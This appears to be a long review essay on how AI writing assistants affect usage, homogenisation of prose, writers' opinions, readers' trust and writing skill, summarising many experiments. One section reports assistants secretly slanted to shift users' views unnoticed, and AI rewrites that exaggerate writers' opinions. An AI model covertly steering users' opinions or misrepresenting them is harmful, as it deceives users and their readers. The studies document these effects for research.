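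OpenAI also gains when its customers use more AI. In its reports, it treats heavy use as a standard for others to reach and compares subscribers with its own staff, who use 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber. The counts may be accurate, but they cannot show that a feature is underused, because "underused" implies that people would benefit from using it more. OpenAI concedes that the amount of text a model generates is an imperfect measure of business value, since a short response can be very valuable.

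OpenAI (2025) said it released a new feature or capability roughly every three days, or about 120 a year. Trying each one for 10 minutes would take a user 20 hours a year. Someone who mainly writes routine emails would be right to ignore most of them, but it is hard to know which few are worth trying.

### Stakes, silent checking and missed gains

Logs rarely show how much a text mattered. The programs that sort messages can recognise a request to make an email more polite, but the email might be about a lunch or a lawsuit. In Anthropic's data, users refined their work in 81.4% of conversations on Saturday, compared with 87.9% on the weekday with the highest rate. Anthropic thinks this may reflect more casual use at the weekend, which would fit the idea that people refine less when the stakes are low. But this is weak evidence, because the gap is small and people also do different things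 on Saturdays, some of which matter to them more than their work.

Usage logs don't record checking that a person does outside the AI tool. The office worker can read a draft, compare the date with her calendar and correct it in her email program, and the log will show only her one request. The log would look the same if she had sent the draft unread. Mysore and colleagues found that users seldom tell the AI whether they are satisfied, so researchers can't rely on comments to tell the two cases apart.

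Keystroke records help a little. One of Jelson's students asked for an introduction and a conclusion, paused for 40 to 50 seconds, and then went on without copying either. The pause suggests the student was reading, but they could have been distracted. In *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) analysed students' chat logs together with their writing projects at Boston University. According to PsyPost, instructors allowed up to half of a submission to be AI text and had students highlight it. Researchers can therefore trace a request through to the work a student hands in, and the stakes are clearer because the work belongs to a real course. However, the instructors had also taught the students about the tool, so their habits may differ from those of people who learn to use it on their own.

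The largest gap in the evidence is what people would have gained by exploring more. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 businesses, in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. The features may have saved the time, or people whose work suited the features may have been more likely to use them. The workers also estimated their own savings, and someone who has put effort into learning a feature may be inclined to think it worthwhile.

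A company could test whether users are missing useful features by choosing some at random, showing them a feature they had never opened, and checking several months later whether they still used it. If many did, they had probably been missing something useful. If most went back to one-line requests, the feature may not have been worth their time, although Fu and Gray's work on inefficient habits suggests that people sometimes abandon a better method too. To tell which explanation was right, the company would also have to measure how long each person's writing took and how good it was, with and without the feature.

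## Experiments on side effects that writers miss or tolerate

An office worker who sends a bland AI draft may not have noticed the blandness, or she may have noticed and not cared. Only the second case fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that low stakes make people care less. Pointing out the problem might lead a writer who missed it to fix the draft, but it would tell a writer who tolerates it nothing new. Some writers may dislike a side effect but accept it because the draft is better in other ways.

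Researchers can ask writers what they noticed, and can warn some of them about an effect to see if they behave differently. Few experiments do both. Most of the experiments below used short paid tasks in which a poor text had little consequence for the writer, and none compared low stakes with high ones. They can show what people miss or tolerate when little is at stake, but not whether the low stakes are the reason.

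### How researchers measure similarity

The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "The meeting has moved to Friday" and "Our meeting is now on Friday" share two words out of ten, so they score 0.2. A weakness of the measure is that sentences with the same meaning, like these, can score low.

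To compare meanings, researchers take the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for two texts and calculate their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96, and the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar meanings score close to 1.

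To measure homogenisation, researchers average the similarity of every pair of texts in a group. Texts on the same topic resemble each other anyway, so a high average suggests that AI made the writing more alike only if it exceeds the average for texts that people wrote on that topic without AI.

High adoption does not always homogenise writing. Ten people could each copy an AI draft word for word and still produce varied texts if the drafts differed.

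### Essays that become more alike

Several earlier experiments found that AI help makes people's texts more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites Doshi and Hauser (2024) as an early example, and Agarwal and colleagues (2025) for evidence that AI help pulls prose from other cultures towards Western styles. Li and colleagues also found less variety with content generation. However, Contractor and Reyes, whose experiment the next section covers, found no such effect.

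In their own experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 native English speakers in the US write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, an AI model to use however they liked. About half of those 55 either didn't use it or used it lightly, for example to look up information or get advice. The rest had it generate much of the essay.

The researchers plotted the essays on a map that placed texts with similar meanings close together. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the unaided ones, while the light users' essays were spread out much like the unaided ones. The map is only a rough guide, because the plotting method can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

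The heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than unaided writers rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. This is some of the most direct evidence that people notice a side effect and tolerate it. But people chose how heavily to use the AI, so those who had it write the essay may have cared least about their voice to begin with.

Noticing a loss of voice is also different from noticing homogenisation, which a writer can't detect from her own draft.

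Polishing can also change more than a writer expects. Abdulhai and colleagues had three AI models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in a common direction. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which made the essays less personal.

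In one case, a model told to correct only grammar reversed part of a student's argument. It changed "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The students never saw these revisions, so we don't know how many they would have rejected. But someone who asks for a grammar check may not reread the text to see whether the argument has changed.

### Borrowed wording and tone

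Welzel and Vincent measured how much an AI suggestion affects people who don't simply copy it. They had 47 Prolific workers read a short story by O. Henry in which a man waits at a former restaurant for a friend he last saw 20 years earlier. The participants then did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The analytical task was to judge whether the man was wise to wait, and the creative task was to rewrite the ending from the friend's point of view.

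The researchers compared every response with the AI suggestion for that task. Responses by people who had not seen the suggestion showed how much similarity to expect by chance. The researchers measured overlap in words, grammatical structure, meaning and tone (whether sentences were positive, negative or neutral).

In the analytical task, seeing the suggestion raised the Jaccard score, which measures word overlap with the suggestion, from 0.104 to 0.128. If a response and the suggestion together contained 200 distinct words, they would share about 26 instead of 21. The score for matching tone roughly doubled, from 0.070 to 0.147, and grammatical structure also became more similar. In the creative task, only tone became clearly more similar. Similarity in meaning did not clearly change in either task, perhaps because everyone was writing about the same story and the unaided responses already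 scored highly.

These results can't show which kind of help has more influence, because the analytical task came with a complete AI answer and the creative task with only an outline. People may borrow more from a full answer, which has more words to borrow than an outline, or analysis may leave less room for variety than fiction.

Most participants knew the AI had influenced them. Thirty-seven of the 47 said they had used the suggestion, and 28 said they would have responded differently without it. Those who used it mentioned its direction more often than its wording. The researchers did not compare each person's account with their similarity scores, so participants may still have misjudged how much they borrowed.

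Welzel and Vincent built a text editor to make the AI's influence easier to see. As people typed, bars showed how closely their draft matched the AI's text. Of the four students who tried it, one worked to bring the bars down, but another saw them and decided, "I could rely more on it." Four people are too few to show whether the display works, but their reactions suggest that it could increase reliance as well as reduce it. Writers could also start to pursue low overlap for its own sake, even if rewording the AI's sentences makes them worse.

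### Opinions that shift without the writer noticing

People seem much less aware of AI's influence on their opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

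People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who had written alone.

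Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Most people in both groups did not think the assistant had affected their argument.

Carelessness explains part of the effect on what people wrote. The researchers scored the opinions in each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good). The assistants shifted posts by 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 points among those who took four to six minutes. People chose how long to spend, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as having firmer opinions. Still, the assistants clearly influenced people who took their time, which suggests that caring more about the text would not fully protect a writer.

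In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how this happens by interviewing 19 people who had just written with a similarly slanted assistant. They replayed a recording of each person's session during the interview. The writers often began reading and judging suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed whatever the AI had raised. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

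The researchers also analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Topics the AI had suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for wording that people had accepted directly. The writer's own choice of topic may explain some of this link, because the assistant continues what a person has already started to write. But the result fits the interviews, and it suggests that a writer can reject every suggested sentence and still end up writing about the AI's topics.

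In both experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistants and used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now old. An ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker and less consistent effect. The office worker's email about a meeting also involves few opinions that an AI could influence.

### Whether warnings help

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether writers miss side effects or tolerate them. In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their finished text. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their own opinion.

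Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time, although they had already written their own paragraph and so saved no work by choosing the AI's. In about half of these cases, they said the AI's version expressed their opinion better.

Separate readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated both versions on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes, with higher scores meaning more acceptable.

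| How the AI version seemed to readers | Average change in rating | How acceptable writers found this |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in its political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers therefore objected to sounding more extreme but often preferred paragraphs that made them sound that way. To find out why, Röttger and colleagues repeated the task with 669 new writers and warned some of them that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. Those writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing the paragraph and again before choosing a version. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred.

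The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text. But the warning only described what AI tends to do and didn't show writers which sentences made them sound extreme. A writer could believe the warning and still think her own paragraph was fine. A stronger test would show writers how readers had rated both versions of their paragraph before asking them to choose.

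Another of their experiments suggests that writers accept the exaggeration because it comes with text that makes them seem clearer and more confident. The researchers had software generate several AI paragraphs and pick the one it predicted would best match the strength of the writer's own opinion. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected paragraphs also did less to make the writers seem clear and confident. Writers may have preferred the original AI text for those qualities without noticing the exaggeration.

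The distortion was smaller when the writer had contributed more. Across 20 of the readers' ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI was given only the writer's rating of the proposal, and 4.8 to 6 points when it revised a finished paragraph. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that editing has fewer drawbacks than content generation, but it also shows that editing can noticeably change how a writer comes across.

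These results seem to conflict with those of Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that heavy AI users were about 69% more likely than unaided writers to stay neutral on whether money leads to happiness. The instructions may explain the difference. Röttger's models always had some information about the writer's opinion and could exaggerate it, while someone who asks for an essay on money and happiness may not state an opinion. Short instructions that leave out the writer's opinion are probably common when little is at stake.

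### How well people judge their own reliance

Writers need to know roughly how large AI's influence is to decide whether to tolerate it. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) studied this with 342 students in China, who answered 24 multiple-choice questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. All the students gave a first answer to each question. One group then gave a final answer alone, another consulted ChatGPT first, and a third consulted ChatGPT and then answered three short questions about why they trusted or rejected the advice.

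ChatGPT raised students' final confidence to 76.1 out of 100, from 68.4 for those working alone. Accuracy also rose, from 65.8% to 72.4%, so most of the extra confidence was justified on average. But when ChatGPT was wrong, students who had not answered the reflection questions accepted its advice 62.4% of the time. They also tended to credit themselves for correct answers and blame the AI or the difficulty of the question for mistakes. Writers who think this way may learn little about what they can do without help.

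Ren also reports that these students underestimated how much they relied on ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is weaker. The measure put students' estimates and their behaviour on relative scales, so it can show that one group underestimated its reliance more than another, but not that students underestimate it in general. The figures are also inconsistent. Given the students' accuracy and how often they accepted wrong advice, their answers must have matched ChatGPT's about 80% of the time, but the paper reports 59%.

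A writer who starts from an AI draft may find it harder to judge the AI's influence, because she has no first answer of her own for comparison.

### What readers notice

A writer has less reason to worry about side effects if readers don't notice them either. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 647 Americans imagined receiving an email from a stranger or someone close to them, in a personal or work setting. The researchers told some participants that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that there was no way to be sure which, and told the rest nothing about AI.

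Participants who knew that AI had written the email thought less of the sender. Participants who were told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if the sender had written it, even though 46% of all participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

The researchers compared these judgements with a simple formula for what a reader should think when unsure:

impression = p_H × I_H + p_AI × I_AI

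I_H is the reader's impression of a sender who definitely wrote the message, I_AI is the impression of a sender who definitely used AI, and p_H and p_AI are the probabilities of the two cases. For example, if I_H is 70 points, I_AI is 50 points, and p_AI is 40%, the reader should give the sender 62 points. Participants were too generous by this standard, even when the researchers reminded them that the sender might have used AI.

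Other research also finds that readers react badly when they know a writer used AI. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a paper on email software, describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which people trusted email writers less after learning that AI was involved. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's character. The messages studied were apologies and accusations, where character matters more than in an email about a meeting.

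AI help can even benefit the writer if readers don't know about it. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p for each of four paragraphs and let them pass some of it to the writer. Readers understood that the writer would receive triple the amount and could return some of it, so passing on more showed more trust. They passed on 1.56p more on average when a paragraph was AI-assisted, and 2.49p more when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. A writer who doesn't disclose using AI may therefore gain from the distortion, while the reader trusts someone the text misrepresents.

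### Small effects across millions of texts

An effect too small to matter in one text can matter across many if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose readers' ratings of texts typically vary by 20 points for unrelated reasons. In an average of 10,000 texts, these differences mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of 20 / √10,000, or 0.2 points. But if AI adds 4.5 points to every text, the average still rises by 4.5 points. AI makes people on both sides of political issues sound more extreme, so a public debate could look more divided than it is.

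Reviews of scientific papers show how this might happen. Detection software classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of the same papers, and found that the AI-generated ones gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on how clear and significant the research was. Thousands of such reviews could together change which research gets published, even though a single generous one makes little difference.

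However, sameness can be harmless or even useful in routine writing. Welzel and Vincent accept that it may be good for people's writing to resemble high-quality AI text. If all emails about a change of time put the new time in the first line, colleagues could read them faster. A similarity score would still show this as a loss of variety.

Some of the sameness also comes from weaker writers catching up. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI raised readers' ratings of writers' confidence by 18.3 points for those who had seemed among the least confident, but by only 2.6 points for those who had already seemed very confident.

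The argument that sameness is harmless is weaker when readers want to learn something about the writer, as with a manager's note of congratulation, than when a text only passes on information. If every employee gets the same warm paragraph, none of them can tell whether the manager noticed their work.

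## Experiments that test writers after the AI is taken away

An office worker whose emails have improved since she started using AI may have become a better writer or may just have a better tool. Because AI helped with all of those emails, someone has to test her without it to find out whether her own writing has improved.

### What an unaided test can show

Psychologists distinguish performance, meaning how well people do while they practise, from learning, meaning what they can still do later. Practice that goes smoothly may teach very little, while practice that feels hard may teach a lot. Aysa Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this distinction to AI and defines the change in a person's ability as

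K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is how well she does unaided before a period of AI use, and K₁ is how well she does unaided afterwards. The quality of the texts she wrote with AI in between doesn't enter the calculation.

Most experiments give AI to some people at random and compare the two groups' final scores. The group with the lower score did not necessarily get worse. Suppose both groups start at 50 points, and a month later the people who practised alone score 60 and the AI users score 55. The AI users learned less, but they lost no skill. The logic-puzzle experiment described earlier had this kind of result, since people with cheap help still improved.

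*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) explains how to run such tests for fact-checking tools, and much of the advice applies to writing. How to interpret a result depends on what the comparison group did. If AI users fall behind people who practised unaided, AI was a worse way to practise, but falling behind people who spent the time on something unrelated is a stronger sign of harm. Trattner also recommends waiting before the test and using new tasks, because an immediate test on familiar material may only measure a passing effect or memory of particular answers.

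A writer whose essays score 80 with AI and 60 without it may have scored 60 before she ever used it, so the drop is not evidence that she lost skill.

### Studies that found no gain, or harm

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), Fan, Tang and colleagues had 117 university students who were writing in English as a second language spend two hours reading about AI and teaching methods and writing an essay on education in 2035. The students then had an hour to revise. The researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to revise with ChatGPT, 25 with a professional writing teacher over live chat, 27 with software that checked their writing, and 30 alone.

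Essays revised with ChatGPT improved the most, even more than those revised with the teacher's help. Students then took a quiz on the reading's subject and another on AI in healthcare, to test whether they could apply what they had learned to a new field. The groups' scores did not differ detectably on either quiz. However, the groups were small, and students got help only after two hours of reading and writing, when it had little chance to affect what they learned. Nobody had to write unaided afterwards, so the experiment did not measure the effect on writing ability.

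The "metacognitive laziness" in the title means leaving the AI to plan, monitor and judge one's work. The students with ChatGPT planned and monitored their work no less often than those working alone, although Aysa Fan's review summarises the evidence as reduced self-monitoring. The groups differed in the order they did things. Students with ChatGPT kept going back and forth between it and their essay, while those working alone more often moved between their essay and the reading. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no well-developed measure of metacognitive laziness.

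A larger set of experiments found harm, but did not test writing. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on fractions and one on reading, with 1,222 participants recruited on Prolific. In each, some participants had an AI assistant beside the questions and could get the right answer by typing a single word. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question without penalty.

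In the reading experiment, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for people who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the other group. The extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in correct answers.

The first fractions experiment found an even larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the comparison was unfair. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could solve the problems for them. The second experiment screened everyone with an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

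Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, because people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The unaided group may also have done better because it had just solved a dozen problems by hand. Participants may have been annoyed at losing the assistant, although the researchers partly allowed for this in the later experiments by giving the unaided group a panel of notes and then removing it.

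The best-known experiment of this kind on essay writing is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues released in 2025. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. In a fourth session, ChatGPT users wrote without it, and people who had used no tools switched to ChatGPT. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Those who stopped using ChatGPT in the fourth session did not fully recover. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) credits the study with introducing the term "cognitive debt".

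Only 18 people took part in that session, split between the two kinds of switch. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to be reasonably sure of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also found that the original paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the final session. Participants wrote about topics they had already covered, so familiarity could have affected their brain activity. Weaker connections may also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

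The quoting result is less worrying than it sounds, because people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write, and quoting doesn't measure how well they write. Stanković and colleagues conclude that the study offers no strong evidence that using AI made people perform worse.

### Studies that found a gain

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025) tested writing directly and on a much larger scale. In the main experiment, 2,238 people on Prolific rewrote a bad cover letter and took a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words. The researchers then randomly chose some to practise on another letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles. Others practised alone or not at all. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and most did so again a day later.

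People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations on the first test and 0.41 the next day. (Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) They had typed only about a quarter as much during practice as those who worked alone. When Lira described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

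In another experiment, practising with AI also led to slightly higher-scoring letters than feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. A further experiment tested why AI helped. Some people saw an AI-rewritten letter but had no chance to practise, and they did as well on the tests as people who had practised with the tool.

The scoring method and the comparison group both make the gain less impressive. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, so people could do well by imitating the tool's layout and short sentences. The advantage was smaller when human readers chose which of two letters was likelier to win an interview. They picked a letter 54% of the time when its writer had practised with AI, and 50% of the time when its writer had practised alone. The people who practised alone did so for about four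 minutes, and a day later they wrote no better than people who hadn't practised at all.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain in knowledge. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students in randomly chosen rooms could use AI, and about 70% of them did. Everyone then took a test without AI, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

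Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they still led by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), and readers rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. Neither later difference quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. More students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during the first test, though nobody broke them in the second session. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules reduces the first test's gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

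Both essays were on the same subject, so the second one mainly shows how much students remembered and how well they could explain it, not whether they had become better at writing in general. The time limit also matters, because students with AI spent as long on the task as the others and used some of the time they saved on writing to read more. An office worker who saves ten minutes on an email is more likely to use the time for something else.

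### Eight weeks in six classes

In most of these experiments, people used AI in only one session. Chen (2026), in *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing*, followed 168 Chinese undergraduates for eight weeks of a course on academic writing in English. Two classes wrote three assignments without AI, two could use ChatGPT freely, and two had "bounded" access. Students with bounded access could ask for feedback, questions and alternative outlines, but not finished paragraphs or complete arguments, and they had to explain what they did with each suggestion. Every student wrote a supervised essay without AI at the start and another at the end.

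| Average writing quality, from 1 to 5 | First essay, unaided | Third assignment | Final essay, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.22 | 3.69 | 3.66 |
| Bounded AI | 3.25 | 3.96 | 3.88 |
| Open AI | 3.20 | 4.15 | 3.59 |

Students with open access to AI wrote better unaided at the end than at the start, and finished only slightly behind those who had never used it. They were further behind on a separate score for the depth of their arguments, at 3.40 compared with 3.57. Looking only at the third assignment would make it seem that open access had taught students the most, while looking only at the last two columns might make it seem that it had damaged their writing.

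The bounded group did best in the end, but the reason is unclear. Its students wrote more of their own text and spent about nine minutes longer drafting each assignment than the open group. They also had to think about every suggestion to explain what they had done with it. Chen assigned whole classes to each kind of access, so one unusually good class could have produced much of the difference. In tests that account for this, the advantage over open access is borderline statistically significant.

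The type of help also seems to have mattered. The two AI groups differed in a combined score for argument, evidence, judgement and revision. In Chen's statistical model, handing over the reasoning to the AI could account for that whole gap, while handing over grammar and vocabulary could account for only about a quarter of it. This is a correlation, but it fits the earlier distinction between editing and content generation.

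### Copying and studying

These results would be easier to reconcile if people learned from studying AI output but not from copying it. Contractor and Reyes develop a version of this idea in which AI explanations make each minute of reading more useful, so students learn more. But once AI writes the essay, students' own reading and drafting no longer improve it, so they do less of both.

Their chat logs seem to support this. Most students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and they scored above the unaided group on both tests. The students who only had AI do the work handed in much better essays than the unaided group in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later. Liu, Christian and colleagues found a similar split in their second fractions experiment. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared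 with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification.

In both cases, though, participants chose how to use the AI, and comparing people by that choice can be misleading. In the fractions experiment, the 37 people who were offered AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, while the group that had no AI solved 77%. Both had worked without AI, so the difference must come largely from the kind of person who turns down help. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and could well have missed differences in ability or determination.

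The evidence from the chat logs is also thin. Nine percent of AI users, probably six or seven students, only had AI do the work. Another 27% both asked for explanations and had AI write some of the text. A detector classified 57% of the text in their essays as AI-generated, yet they scored higher than any other group on the first test. Copying doesn't seem to have stopped them from learning, perhaps because they had also asked questions.

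In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 900 adults to three ways of writing an essay, instead of letting them choose. The essay was on a public question, such as whether to ban private cars from city centres. One group could not open the AI until they had submitted their own position and an outline. They then had to compare the AI's points with theirs, record a disagreement and rewrite the text in their own words. The researchers told a second group to have the AI write the essay and use its text with minimal changes. The third group wrote without AI. Between 15 and 20 minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay unaided.

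In the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's text directly scored 0.38 points lower for reasoning, on a seven-point scale, than people who had never had AI. Those who had drafted first did no worse than the no-AI group. The researchers analysed only 659 participants, partly because they removed 69 people from the no-AI group whose essays looked AI-written. Deciding which essays looked AI-written was subjective, but putting those people back hardly changed the result.

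This experiment is the best evidence that copying AI text can hurt a person's next piece of writing, but it is weaker evidence that studying AI text helps. People who drafted first scored 0.21 points higher than people without AI, a difference that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. They had also done several things that the copying group hadn't, including writing an outline, which is good practice even if nobody reads the AI's version afterwards. Liu, Guo and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the effects of these steps. They also say they designed the copying condition as an extreme case rather than a model of ordinary use, though it does resemble what the office worker does with her emails.

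Lira's cover letter experiment supports the other half of the explanation. People who practised with the AI tool could have copied its output, but they improved just as much as people who could only look at an AI-written letter and had nowhere to copy it. Nearly all of those who used the tool changed the AI's text at least once, so they had presumably read some of it.

Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards working with the AI, rather than having it do the work, scored higher later. One of these four was a trial in which about 1,000 secondary-school students practised maths with GPT-4. According to Aysa Fan's review, students with the ordinary version scored 17% lower on a later exam than students without AI, while those whose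 version gave hints showed no detectable harm. In another of the six experiments, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores.

Fan points out that a person can follow hints passively or check a finished answer carefully. Even though researchers can control what the tool offers, they can't directly control how much a person thinks in response.

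### Other reasons for the conflicting results

The experiments also differed in what they tested and when. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between people who had used AI and people who had not. The figures for Chen are approximate and do not account for differences between classes. The table leaves out Kosmyna's study because its final session was too small to give a useful estimate.

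| Experiment | Test without AI | Time since AI use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, reading | Reading questions | None | −0.42 |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second fractions experiment | Fractions | None | −0.20 |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues, direct copying | New essay | 15–20 minutes | −0.28 |
| Chen, open access | New essay | About a week | −0.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Quizzes | Up to a day | None detected |
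| Contractor and Reyes | Essay on the same subject | About a week | +0.24 |
| Lira, practice with AI | New cover letter | One day | +0.41 |
| Chen, bounded access | New essay | About a week | +0.7 |

One possible reason for the pattern is that only some finished texts show the skill that went into them. Anyone can see the short sentences and clear headings in a good cover letter. But the answer to a fractions problem doesn't show how to reach it, and a polished argument doesn't show which objections the writer considered and dropped. Lira suggests that examples may teach less in mathematics and programming for this reason. If so, the office worker might learn to put the new meeting time in the first line just from seeing AI do it, but she would learn less about how to refuse a client's request.

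People may also pay more attention when they expect a test. Lira's participants knew while they practised that they would later have to write without AI, and could earn money by doing it well. Chen's students knew about the final essay from the beginning, and Contractor and Reyes told theirs to expect tests on the subject. In the fractions and reading experiments, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. Office workers won't be tested on their emails, and Lira thinks people would learn less from AI at work, where they are often short of time and have other reasons to get the text finished.

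Immediate tests may exaggerate harm that soon passes, but the harm doesn't always disappear with time. Fan's review describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted chatbot use or by traditional methods. On a surprise memory test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. The test didn't measure how well they wrote.

### Whether anyone lost a writing skill

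None of these seven studies shows that people lost a writing skill they already had, and only one was well suited to detecting such a loss. Five had people write unaided after using AI, but this also requires a comparable unaided sample from before they used it. Kosmyna's ChatGPT users had ChatGPT from their first session, and Contractor and Reyes tested students' knowledge at the start but not their writing. Lira's participants had two minutes for their first letter and seven for the later one, so it is hard to say how much their writing changed.

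Liu, Guo and colleagues collected an essay before people used AI, but that essay was less than half as long as the final one. The no-AI group scored about the same on both. The people who copied AI text started slightly ahead of that group and finished behind it, so they probably did worse than they had earlier in the same session. Tiredness or a drop in effort could explain this. The researchers call it an immediate effect, not a lasting loss of skill.

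That leaves Chen's study, which compared essays of the same length written under the same conditions eight weeks apart. Average scores rose in every group, but the students were taking a writing course throughout. The teaching could have hidden a loss of skill that would appear in an office worker who gets no instruction and writes less and less on her own.

Research on experienced professionals tests the claim about skill loss more directly. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. After using it, senior lawyers did better unaided work, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise what was good in the AI's drafts.

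Trattner describes a less reassuring result from medicine, in a study of colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel) at several hospitals. Doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have changed over the same period, and spotting a growth on a screen is very different from writing a letter.

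### How much was at stake

Three of the seven studies clearly used low-stakes tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers. Contractor and Reyes paid students $50 for attending both sessions and gave them lottery tickets for good work, but the prizes came to only about $14 per student. Lira's participants did a short online exercise with a small bonus. In three of the other studies, participants wrote essays for research, so a bad essay probably had little consequence for them. Only Chen's students wrote as part of a course.

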